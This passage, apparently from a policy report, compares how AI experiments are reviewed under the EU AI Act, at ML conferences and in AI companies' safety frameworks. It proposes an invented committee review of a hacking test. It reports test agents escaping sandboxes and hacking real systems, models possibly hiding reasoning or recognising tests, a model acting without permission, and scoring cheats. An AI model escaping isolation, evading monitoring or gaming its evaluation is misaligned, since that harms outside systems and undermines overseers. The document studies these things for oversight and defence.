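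Article 60 governs such tests when they involve a "high-risk" system and take place outside a regulatory sandbox, a test programme that a national authority supervises. "High-risk" is a legal category in the Act and depends on what the system is for. Annex III lists the relevant uses, which include recruitment, marking exams, assessing creditworthiness and controlling borders. A company that wants to test recruitment software on real applicants must meet these conditions, among others:

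- It submits a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, and obtains approval for the plan and the test.
- It registers the test in an EU database.
- It finishes within six months, or within a year if it notifies the authority and explains why it needs longer.
- It obtains the informed consent of the people on whom it tests the system, who can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.
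- Qualified people oversee the test, and they can reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

Police forces may test a system without people's consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm those people. The company must report any serious incident and reduce the danger immediately. If it cannot, it must suspend or end the test. The authority can inspect without warning and order changes or a halt.

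If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the Act treats the test as approved, except in countries whose law does not provide for tacit approval, where the company must keep waiting. As with the FDA's 30-day rule, a test may begin before anyone has examined it if the regulator falls behind.

This is less alarming for recruitment software because an employer can reconsider an applicant whom the system wrongly rejected, whereas nobody can reverse a cyberattack in the same way. Article 60 does not require the authority to consult an independent expert or answer an expert's objections, although any ethics review required by other laws still applies.

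Amendments to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), they moved the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

Article 60 is in a separate chapter of the Act, and the Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, so the testing rules appear to apply already. If so, a company now needs approval to test recruitment software on real applicants, but can sell the same software until December 2027 without meeting the high-risk requirements. This gives the company a reason to skip the formal test until then.

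The Act would probably not have stopped an experiment like Zurich's, even inside the EU. Arguing with strangers on a forum is not one of the listed uses unless the aim is to influence how they vote, and the exemption for scientific research might also apply. A test of a hacking agent on a closed network would normally count as development before release, which is also exempt. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but they do not need an authority's permission to train one.

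### Checks at publication

Many AI researchers first go through ethics review when they submit a paper, usually after they have collected their data and run their experiments. The three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, use some combination of ethics statements, checklists and flags that reviewers can raise. A conference can still reject the paper, ask for a more candid account of the risks or press the authors to restrict access to a dangerous dataset. In 2021, NeurIPS accepted several papers subject to ethical conditions and rejected one on ethical grounds.

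In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers' flags change the research. Reviewers flagged 2,498 submissions to ICLR, with the yearly number rising from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of all the flagged submissions, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The team found later public versions of 446 of these and compared each with the original.

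| What the authors changed in response to the concern | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 |
| Mainly the wording, such as the discussion of harms | 153 |
| Procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 |
| Methods, such as the data or the evaluation | 5 |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 |

In 83% of the papers, the methods and procedures that had worried a reviewer stayed the same. Some authors made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection. The next conference's reviewers might never learn of the concern, since only one reviewer had raised it in most of the 25 cases the team read closely.

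The study may understate the effect of flags, because it leaves out projects that authors abandoned and papers that the conference accepted. It may also overstate the effect, since some of the 76 teams that changed their methods or procedures might have done so anyway. Some flags will also have been mistaken, and a team that ignores a mistaken flag has done nothing wrong.

Nishi and colleagues want authors who resubmit a paper to disclose confidentially any concerns flagged earlier, so that an independent ethics reviewer can look at those concerns again. This would make it harder to avoid an unresolved objection by submitting to another venue. They also propose that conferences require a short ethics submission before the full paper, while the authors can still change the experiment.

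An early submission would be closer to the reviews that medicine and biology require, but a conference can do little more than refuse the paper. Refusal matters very little to a company that can announce its results on its own website, though it matters a good deal to a doctoral student who needs publications.

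## How AI companies handle reviewers' objections

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind develop some of the world's most capable AI models, and each largely decides for itself whether to go ahead with a risky training run or test. All three have published frameworks describing how they assess the dangers. Reviewers inside and outside the companies can object, but at Anthropic and OpenAI senior executives can usually overrule them.

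### Who advises and who decides

Anthropic makes the Claude models. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. It goes through these steps:

1. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues comment on the draft, looking particularly for weak methods and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders as well.
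3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report and the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans to develop or release models can go ahead.
4. They send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that can appoint some of the directors.

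An employee's objection therefore reaches people who could challenge the executives, but only after the executives have decided. None of these steps requires the executives to publish the objection or answer it in writing.

The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk". This is the argument that a company's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The extra approval is sensible because every company could make this argument while the total danger kept rising.

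An outside review is compulsory only when the report both covers a model that has reached the policy's threshold for automating AI research and has had so much removed from its public version by Anthropic that readers could not judge its conclusions. Since April, the trust has also been able to request a review and approve the choice of reviewers, according to the company's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026).

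The outside reviewers publish their disagreements, which gives their objections more weight than an employee's. But they receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so the executives will normally have decided before the review is finished. Anthropic says it will try to get outside reviews finished before the board considers a report.

OpenAI relies on a Safety Advisory Group of its own leaders. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group can recommend releasing a model, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. A board committee oversees these decisions.

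The company's leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and can make decisions without consulting them. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". The equivalent in a drug trial would be a sponsor that chooses the ethics committee and can overrule it.

OpenAI keeps a record of the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary unless the information is highly sensitive. The chair decides the group's position when necessary. The record-keeping rule covers the reasons for that position but does not mention dissenting members' reasons, so the records could make a divided group look united.

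In May 2026 OpenAI added a second framework to explain how it complies with Californian and European law, but the older one remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework covers models the company has released and, only in some cases, its internal use of models. By mid-August OpenAI had dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and given its duties to other groups, according to an AI-generated news summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

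When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind requires "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to review and approve its plan for responding. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes this rule, which names three internal councils as examples, joined by "and/or". Their approval counts for more than the advice of OpenAI's group, but the rule does not specify which council must act or what happens if two of them disagree.

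The Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks mainly cover models, and neither requires a report on each experiment. OpenAI's applies to planned releases, to important agents that only its staff use, and to models still in development only if the company's forecasts suggest a severe risk. If Anthropic starts using a powerful new model internally between two risk reports, it reviews that decision in the next report. A team could therefore test a hacking agent without a written assessment of that particular test.

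### METR's objections to Anthropic's reports

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. The first was a trial report from October 2025 on "sabotage risk", the danger that a model acting on its own would contribute to a later catastrophe. In it, Anthropic concluded that the risk from its Claude Opus 4 model was very low but not negligible.

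METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk was low and sorts METR's objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the main conclusion, a significant issue casts real doubt on a supporting claim, and a critical issue probably undermines the main conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones. After Anthropic revised its report, the review listed nine minor issues and three significant ones, some of them new, and no critical ones.

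The three significant issues were these:

- Anthropic relied partly on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A model might learn to pursue a harmful goal without writing about it.
- The model might recognise when it was being tested and behave better, to a greater extent than Anthropic had allowed for.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some forms of sabotage, such as corrupting the data used to train later models.

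METR also asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, because such pressure might teach the model to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who saw only the finished report would probably have missed this.

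Anthropic published its report with the three significant issues still open. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that they did not endorse every concern and could have settled some disagreements with more time, but thought it better to publish than to wait for consensus on difficult questions. METR's review and a critique by another Anthropic team appeared alongside the report, so readers could see which points were still in dispute, something the HFEA's published file on the Crick licence never made clear.

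Publishing was easy to justify because Claude Opus 4 was already in use. Waiting for agreement would have kept the assessment from the public without making anybody safer. By contrast, waiting to start a dangerous experiment would delay the benefit but also prevent the danger.

METR had unusually good access but was not fully independent. It read the unredacted report and was allowed to interview staff, but interviewed only one person before it finished the review. Anthropic could check the review for confidential information before publication, and METR says Anthropic made no changes.

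In February 2026 Anthropic published a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. In March METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more. Its main disagreement, as with the first report, was about whether the model could recognise tests. Objections can easily recur in this way when a company does not have to resolve them before moving on to the next model.

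The strongest criticism came in May, when METR reviewed a section of another Anthropic report from February. This section argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought it said little about the overall risk:

- The sample was too small.
- The answer options were too coarse, and the way the survey framed its questions was a problem.
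- Earlier METR research had found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind.
- Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

METR also objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

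### A right conclusion and an adequate case

In May, METR found that the risk was very low but that Anthropic's report did not show this. Both findings can be true, because a conclusion can be correct even when the argument for it contains a mistake. Once a system has been used for some time without serious problems, reviewers can reasonably judge the risk to be low on that basis. Reviewers deciding whether to allow its use in the first place have no such record, so they must rely on the argument.

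| Review | Did METR accept the conclusion? | Did METR find the case adequate? | What else supported the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Yes | Mostly, with three significant issues | Experience with earlier models and the model's limited abilities |
| March 2026 | Yes | Partly, because several supporting claims were weak | Weeks of public use without a major incident |
| May 2026 | Yes | No | METR's own tests, and no public reports that the model had automated research in a key field |

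Public use provides better evidence on some questions than on others. If Claude Opus 4.6 could have automated a whole field of research, somebody would probably have noticed within a few months. A few weeks without an incident are much weaker evidence about the risk of a rare disaster, just as a clean record is weak evidence of how well an ethics committee decides.

All three reviews assessed models that people were already using. Nobody can observe a proposed experiment before deciding whether to allow it, so the case for it has to be adequate on its own. If a US ethics committee reached the same verdict on a proposal as METR did in May, the right decision would be to defer the proposal, even if the members suspected that the risk was low.

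### When test agents reached real systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased one. OpenAI had made all of them less likely to refuse hacking tasks, according to its *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*. Testers have good reason to do this, since a model that refuses a task does not reveal whether it could do it. But it also removes one of the safeguards that ordinary users would encounter.

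The test's safety depended on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agents away from outside systems. The sandbox failed, and the model that escaped was not being monitored, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the training of its most advanced models and on their use by staff, which it considered riskier.

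OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded activity through a new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. An alert at that point would have left plenty of time to stop the test. However, OpenAI was testing the system on an incident it already understood, so the result does not show that the system would catch a different escape.

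The August account does not identify who approved the test. The Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee were to review the incident. A reviewer could have exposed the weakness simply by asking who would notice if the sandbox failed, and how soon, just as a simple question could have exposed the problem with the ten-minute intervals in the TGN1412 trial.

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research that let them execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It examined each piece of work separately before letting it resume. On 7 August, it concluded that Astra, an upcoming model that had not taken part in the attack, might have "Critical" hacking abilities. A model at this level could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help.

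OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold. It had never before paused development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). However, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident.

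Work involving Astra or hacking could resume only once it met a stricter security standard. The new requirements for research included these:

- Any work that runs code written by a model needs stronger isolation.
- A single breach must not be enough to give a model access to the internet.
- An automated system monitors all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

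Before the largest run, OpenAI carried out smaller training runs and tests to see how the model behaved, a form of staged approval. There was no deadline after which work could restart without meeting the requirements. Amelia Glaese, who leads safety research at the company, said staff could not proceed until they met them, "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

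OpenAI also adopted a stop rule. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The rule is well designed in one respect, because the teams don't have to confirm a breach before pausing, but an agent can do a great deal in those 30 minutes.

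The pause was less automatic than OpenAI's framework had suggested. The 2025 version said the company would halt development of a model with Critical hacking abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also said the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra may have reached it first. OpenAI had not yet written the safeguard standard when it made its finding. It announced a rewrite of the framework 11 days later, and by then some training and testing of Astra already met the new requirements and could continue.

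After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic found that its own models had also breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports 141,006 cases in which a model had unintended internet access, including three in which it hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Its staff had assumed that the models had no internet connection, which they could have checked before the tests began.

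On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, Business Today reported. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's later account. The company has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

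Isolation had failed again within about two months despite the new controls, but monitoring made the second failure much less serious. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, described a stronger offline environment and the return to training the company's most advanced models. The company had used its strongest models to attack the environment, and they found ways out of the isolated machines and new routes to the internet. Discovering such gaps this way is much better than discovering them in a live test, but finding several gives little assurance that none are left.

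### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that structured safety documents "should be required" before anyone continues a reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time). Ideally, each document would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

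The idea of applying safety cases to training dates back to at least 2024, when *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggested that developers use them to explain why a system was safe enough to develop or deploy. The paper counted training as part of development.

A safety case commits a company to more than the risk reports that METR reviewed, because the company has to show that the risk is below a fixed limit. Bowman and colleagues chose the name "risk report" because they were only describing how high the risk was. When there is a limit, the work has to wait if a reviewer concludes that the company has not shown that it meets it. Without a limit, the company can carry on even if a reviewer calls the evidence inadequate, as METR did in May.

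OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff run the work, and the investigation of model misbehaviour. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities appear as models improve and make AI harder to analyse than aviation or nuclear power. The first safety cases may therefore not be very rigorous, which is a reason to do the riskiest work in small steps, so that a weak argument puts less at stake.

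OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases by 18 November. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's conclusions, and the board's committee may oversee them. Both bodies are part of OpenAI, and the wording does not guarantee that either will examine every case.

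In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz doubts whether the September proposal would be enough, but thinks carrying it out in full would be a vast improvement. Its effect depends largely on who can reject a safety case. If the team that wants to continue a training run also judges its own safety case, it can set aside objections as easily as before.

### Evaluators inside the companies

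Outside evaluators could object earlier if they worked inside the companies and saw plans before the work began. METR has already taken part in such an exercise at Anthropic, in which evaluators tested the company's defences from within. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in September 2026 to embedding outside evaluators, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

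Such evaluators would need the kind of access that METR had in a trial earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission, but it did not think they could make one hard to shut down.

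The companies could not veto the report, an improvement on some earlier agreements. But any of them could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, and they could remove confidential information about themselves. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its judgement. Even without being asked, an evaluator has a reason to choose its objections carefully when its access depends on a company's goodwill.

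Embedding evaluators within a company would solve the problem of timing, but executives could still overrule evaluators who can only advise. The pledges would be more useful if evaluators could publish objections that the company had rejected, and if a company that ended the arrangement had to say so publicly.

METR tentatively plans another assessment for late 2026. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to form a joint body to set safety standards by early 2027. The body could stop companies from writing their own standards at the last minute, as OpenAI did with Astra, though its founders would be the companies its standards restrict.

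### Should the companies keep the decision?

The companies' main argument is about competition. Anthropic originally pledged in its policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argues in its current policy that if careful companies paused, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

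If this is right, it is an argument for rules that bind every company instead of letting each judge itself. Anthropic largely agrees, and writes in its policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to oversee all the leading developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate.

The companies can also argue that their own staff understand the systems best and can act fastest. OpenAI can now stop a model in seconds, while an outside committee might need weeks to meet. Anthropic says that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for the kind of outside review it wants. These are good reasons to let staff stop an experiment at any time, but weaker reasons to let the company decide alone to start one, because a planned experiment can usually wait for an answer.

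Internal objections sometimes prevail. In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers found that the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to act without permission. According to Mowshowitz, Altman described this as a normal decision about a product that would not have been good for users. The safety objection therefore aligned at least partly with the company's commercial interest. An objection to a valuable internal experiment would be a harder test, since no customers would complain.

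Critics doubt that companies will keep to their own limits when doing so is expensive. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what look like good release decisions, but he expects any leading company to change or get around a threshold if a model crosses it and seems harmless. He also notes that Anthropic's trust did not use its power to request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report, which covered an unreleased model somewhat more capable than the company's Mythos 5.

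Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026. Some of the changes made it stricter, including the one that gave the trust this power. But because the executives propose the changes and the board approves them, the company can also loosen its rules, whereas a laboratory cannot change the conditions of its HFEA licence.

The people who may suffer from a failed test are often outside the company, as the staff of Hugging Face were. They did not agree to the risk, and the frameworks give them no say before a test begins. The same concern is part of the case for the new US body that will review dangerous pathogen research.

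## Applying the procedures to a proposed high-risk AI experiment

AI companies do not need outside approval for their internal hacking tests, so there is no real decision that illustrates how the review procedures used in medicine and biology would handle such a test. The proposal below is invented, as are its company, committee and figures.

### An invented proposal

Before releasing a new model, a company wants to know whether it could break into a well-defended corporate network. The model normally refuses hacking tasks, which would hide whether it can do them, so the team plans to switch the refusals off. The team will then have the model try twelve times to break into a copy of a corporate network, on machines that should have no connection to anything else. If all twelve attempts fail, the company will announce that the model cannot break into a well-defended corporate network.

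The proposal goes to a national committee of seven members, who can refuse it. No law tells such a committee what it must find, so suppose that it adapts the Common Rule and needs four findings:

- The test creates no more risk for outsiders than its question requires.
- The remaining risk is reasonable, given what the team will learn.
- Someone would notice if the model got out and could stop it quickly.
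- The people in charge are competent to do their jobs.

Expert reviewers have raised three objections that the company's replies did not settle. No independent specialist has checked that the network is isolated. The scoring cannot distinguish a real break-in from cheating, such as finding an answer file that the team left in the network or editing the score. Twelve attempts are too few to show that the model cannot do something. Separately, the incident lead, who would order a halt in an emergency, has not finished the required training.

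For each problem, the committee follows HHS's guidance and asks whether it could make every finding if the company met a condition that the committee can state now.

| Problem | Condition the committee can state | Could it then make the findings? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody independent has checked the isolation | Outside specialists try to get out of the network and find no way | Yes | Pre-start condition |
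| The scoring cannot detect cheating | None yet, because nobody knows what would fix it | No | Bars approval |
| There are too few attempts | The company drops the claim that the model cannot do it | Yes | Limits the conclusion |
| The incident lead is not fully trained | The lead finishes the training and passes a drill, or a trained deputy takes over | Yes | Pre-start condition |

The isolation objection concerns the greatest danger, but the committee can still approve the experiment because it is clear what is missing and specialists can supply it before the first attempt. The condition has to state what counts as passing. If it required only "an independent check", the company could satisfy it with a brief review by a sympathetic consultant. Even a thorough check can miss a gap, and IT之家 reported that OpenAI concluded after its July incident that isolation alone cannot contain highly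 capable models. The committee therefore also needs to require monitoring that would still work if the isolation failed.

The scoring objection sounds less alarming, but it prevents the committee from finding the risk reasonable. If nobody can tell whether the model broke in or cheated, the company would run a dangerous test and learn little. The committee asks the reviewer what change would resolve the objection, but the reviewer cannot say, because the company has not shown that its records reveal how the model reached each result. The objection also raises a safety problem, since a model looking for a shortcut to a high score might look outside the test network.

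The objection about numbers affects only what the company may claim. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a model that completes a task has proved it can do at least that much. Failures prove much less. A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all twelve attempts about 28% of the time. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 5%, the company would need 59 failures in a row.

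The committee could require 59 attempts, but each attempt gives the model another chance to escape. If that chance were 0.1% per attempt, increasing the number of attempts from 12 to 59 would raise the total risk from about 1.2% to 5.7%. It is safer to allow 12 attempts and let the company report only that the model broke in or that it failed to break in in 12 attempts. The test is still worth running, because a single success would show that the model needs stronger safeguards before release. If the test were useful only for proving the model harmless, this objection would bar approval too.

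To settle the training problem, the committee asks for a drill as well as a certificate, because the incident lead has to recognise an escape and stop it under pressure.

### From deferral to approval with conditions

At its first meeting, the committee defers the proposal because of the scoring. It also tells the company which conditions it expects to attach, so the isolation check can begin in the meantime.

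The company returns with a new scoring plan. Two specialists from outside the team will read the complete record of each apparent success, which will count only if both independently judge it genuine. The company tested this without running the new model by giving the specialists 40 old recordings, 20 of which showed cheating. They caught all 20 and accepted the other 20. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since a pair who miss one cheat in seven would still catch all 20 about 5% of the time. The reviewer accepts the plan for a test this small, but it would not work for thousands of attempts because nobody could read all the records.

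The committee then votes five to two to approve the test with these conditions:

| Condition | Evidence the company must supply | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| The network has no way out | Outside specialists spent ten days trying to get out, with the help of a capable AI model. The company closed every gap they found, and a second attempt found none. | A security specialist whom the committee names |
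| Someone would notice an escape | In a surprise drill, the monitoring system alerts a person within five minutes | The same specialist |
| Staff can stop the model | The model's output ends within one minute of an order, and also ends if the stopping system breaks down | The same specialist |
| The incident lead is ready | The lead has the training certificate and halted the model correctly in the drill | An administrator checks the certificate, and the specialist watches the drill |
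| The claims match the evidence | The protocol contains the agreed wording for reporting results | An administrator |

Before signing, the security specialist must consult the reviewer who raised the isolation objection. The committee that approved Jesse Gelsinger's gene therapy trial went further by having its main reviewers check the response themselves.

By its own account, OpenAI already has a control that meets the condition on stopping. The company introduced Control Room in November 2026, and *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the system denies all requests for model output if it becomes unavailable. A breakdown therefore stops the work instead of leaving it unsupervised.

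The approval allows one stage at a time:

1. The team rehearses twice with an older, publicly available model whose refusals are still on. This checks the monitoring, scoring and stopping.
2. The new model makes one attempt with its refusals off. Nobody starts another for two working days, while the security specialist and the two scorers read the record.
3. The model makes the other eleven attempts one at a time. Each starts only after the specialist has read the record of the previous one.

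Stages protect people less well here than in a drug trial. The first volunteer's reaction can spare the second, but the first escape could do all the damage. What the early attempts can reveal is a near miss, so the stop rules cover those too:

- If the model reaches any outside system, the company ends the test and warns the system's owner. Only the full committee can allow a restart.
- If the model tries to reach an outside system and fails, the attempt ends. The next one waits until the specialist knows what happened and confirms that the isolation held.
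- If monitoring fails for more than a minute, the attempt ends.
- If the model changes its score or the monitoring records, the attempt ends and does not count as a success.

The rule on failed tries may halt the test often, which would be impractical in a large programme but is tolerable with twelve attempts.

The two members who voted against approval agreed with the security reviewer, who never withdrew the isolation objection. The minutes record the dispute under these headings:

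- **The objection.** The model may be better at finding a way out than the specialists who checked the network.
- **What would have satisfied the dissenters.** A different organisation would run the test at a site with no physical link to the outside.
- **Why the majority disagreed.** Building such a site would take a year, during which the company could release the model without knowing what it can do. Monitoring and the single first attempt reduce the risk enough.
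- **What would show that the dissenters were right.** The model finds a way out that the specialists missed. The committee would then reconsider the whole approval.

The committee publishes the vote and this record within 30 days, without technical details that could help an attacker. Writing down in advance what would count against the majority's view makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

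The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, recently went through something similar without an outside committee. It had given agents internet access in a hacking test to mirror the tools a real attacker would have, and in a few runs the agents used it to act against real targets. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its highest-risk hacking tests and set itself three conditions for resuming them: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designed the tests and their environments.

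By 1 October AISI had made the changes and could resume most testing. These were sensible pre-start conditions, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work. But AISI set the conditions itself and also announced that it had met them. Before the original test, a committee would also have asked whether the research question required internet access.

### Published designs for AI research review

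*Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) gives the most detailed design for a dedicated committee, modelled on the institutional biosafety committees that review genetic engineering in the United States. Each institution would have a local committee of at least seven people, with expertise in designing and programming AI and at least one member from outside the institution. The local committee would send the riskiest projects to a federal one.

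Biosafety committees sort organisms into four risk groups, and Jordan does the same for AI systems. For the lowest group, researchers would only have to notify the committee before starting. For the second, they would generally need its approval. Projects in the top two groups could go to the federal committee, in some cases only for advice. Classroom demonstrations on contained systems would be exempt.

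The risk groups don't fit a hacking test well. They depend mainly on how far a system could interfere with people's decisions and welfare, and the examples range from game software to a superintelligence that copies itself beyond human control. The hypothetical test might look harmless if its network is isolated and very dangerous if it isn't, and the dispute is over whether it is isolated. Biologists avoid this problem by classifying the organism before they choose the laboratory. An AI committee could similarly classify a test by what the model might do if it escaped. Jordan also wants the federal committee to review AI tools that could enhance weapons, which might cover some hacking tests that the risk groups leave out.

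A more serious problem is that Jordan's committee would assess the risk of harm but not criticise research methods. It could consider the objection about isolation but perhaps not the one about scoring, which was the only objection that barred approval. This limit would prevent the committee from second-guessing every design, much as UK ethics committees leave scientific quality to others. However, someone else would then have to establish that a dangerous test can answer its research question.

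The federal layer also has a mixed history. Jordan modelled it partly on the NIH committee that approved Gelsinger's trial. In April 2019, six months before Jordan's design appeared, the NIH turned that committee into a forum for discussing new technologies more generally.

Later proposals give less detail about membership but often include stronger powers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a gradual path in which companies would first notify regulators of their largest planned training runs, then submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually need approval, as rocket launches already do. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) suggests an international body that could require approval for high-risk AI research. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) proposes institutions with veto power and would make funding depend on accepting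 it.

| Design | What would trigger review | Who would sit | Who could refuse | Would it cover the invented test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | A researcher's submission, with riskier projects going to the federal committee | At least seven people, including AI specialists and an outsider | The local committee, and the federal one for the riskiest work | Probably, but perhaps not the scoring objection |
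| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | A large planned training run | Regulators, possibly with outside assessors | Regulators, if the final step is adopted | Probably not, because the model is already trained |
| *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* | High-risk AI research | Researchers, policymakers, ethicists and security experts | The international body | Yes, if the body classed it as high-risk |
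| *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* | Applying for funding or preparing to publish | Bodies with varied expertise | Those bodies | Only if the company needed the funding or wanted to publish |

The table shows how much the results depend on what triggers a review. A rule about training runs is easy to apply because the runs are large and expensive, but the incidents of 2026 mostly happened when companies tested models they had already trained. A rule that relies on researchers to report their own high-risk tests covers more, but it needs audits like those in the U.S. Government policy on pathogens.

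Existing biology screens would not fill the gap. The first question in NTI's *Guidance for assessing biosecurity and biosafety risks*, a screening tool for funders, is whether a project is entirely computational. If it is, the funder must use other guidelines, because NTI is still developing its own for computational work. A forum proposal, *What would an IRB like policy for AI experiments look like*, has a different purpose, since it is mainly about how experiments treat the AI systems themselves.

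Two proposals from autumn 2026 would give outsiders enough access to see an internal test before it starts. Under *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), outside assessors would examine how a company monitors its AI agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether the models behave as intended. These are the right questions for the hypothetical experiment, but the assessors could only advise. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) asks the industry who can stop an unsafe development process and on what grounds. It would start with voluntary audits and later make them compulsory, with accredited outside auditors.

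### Would the procedures work for AI?

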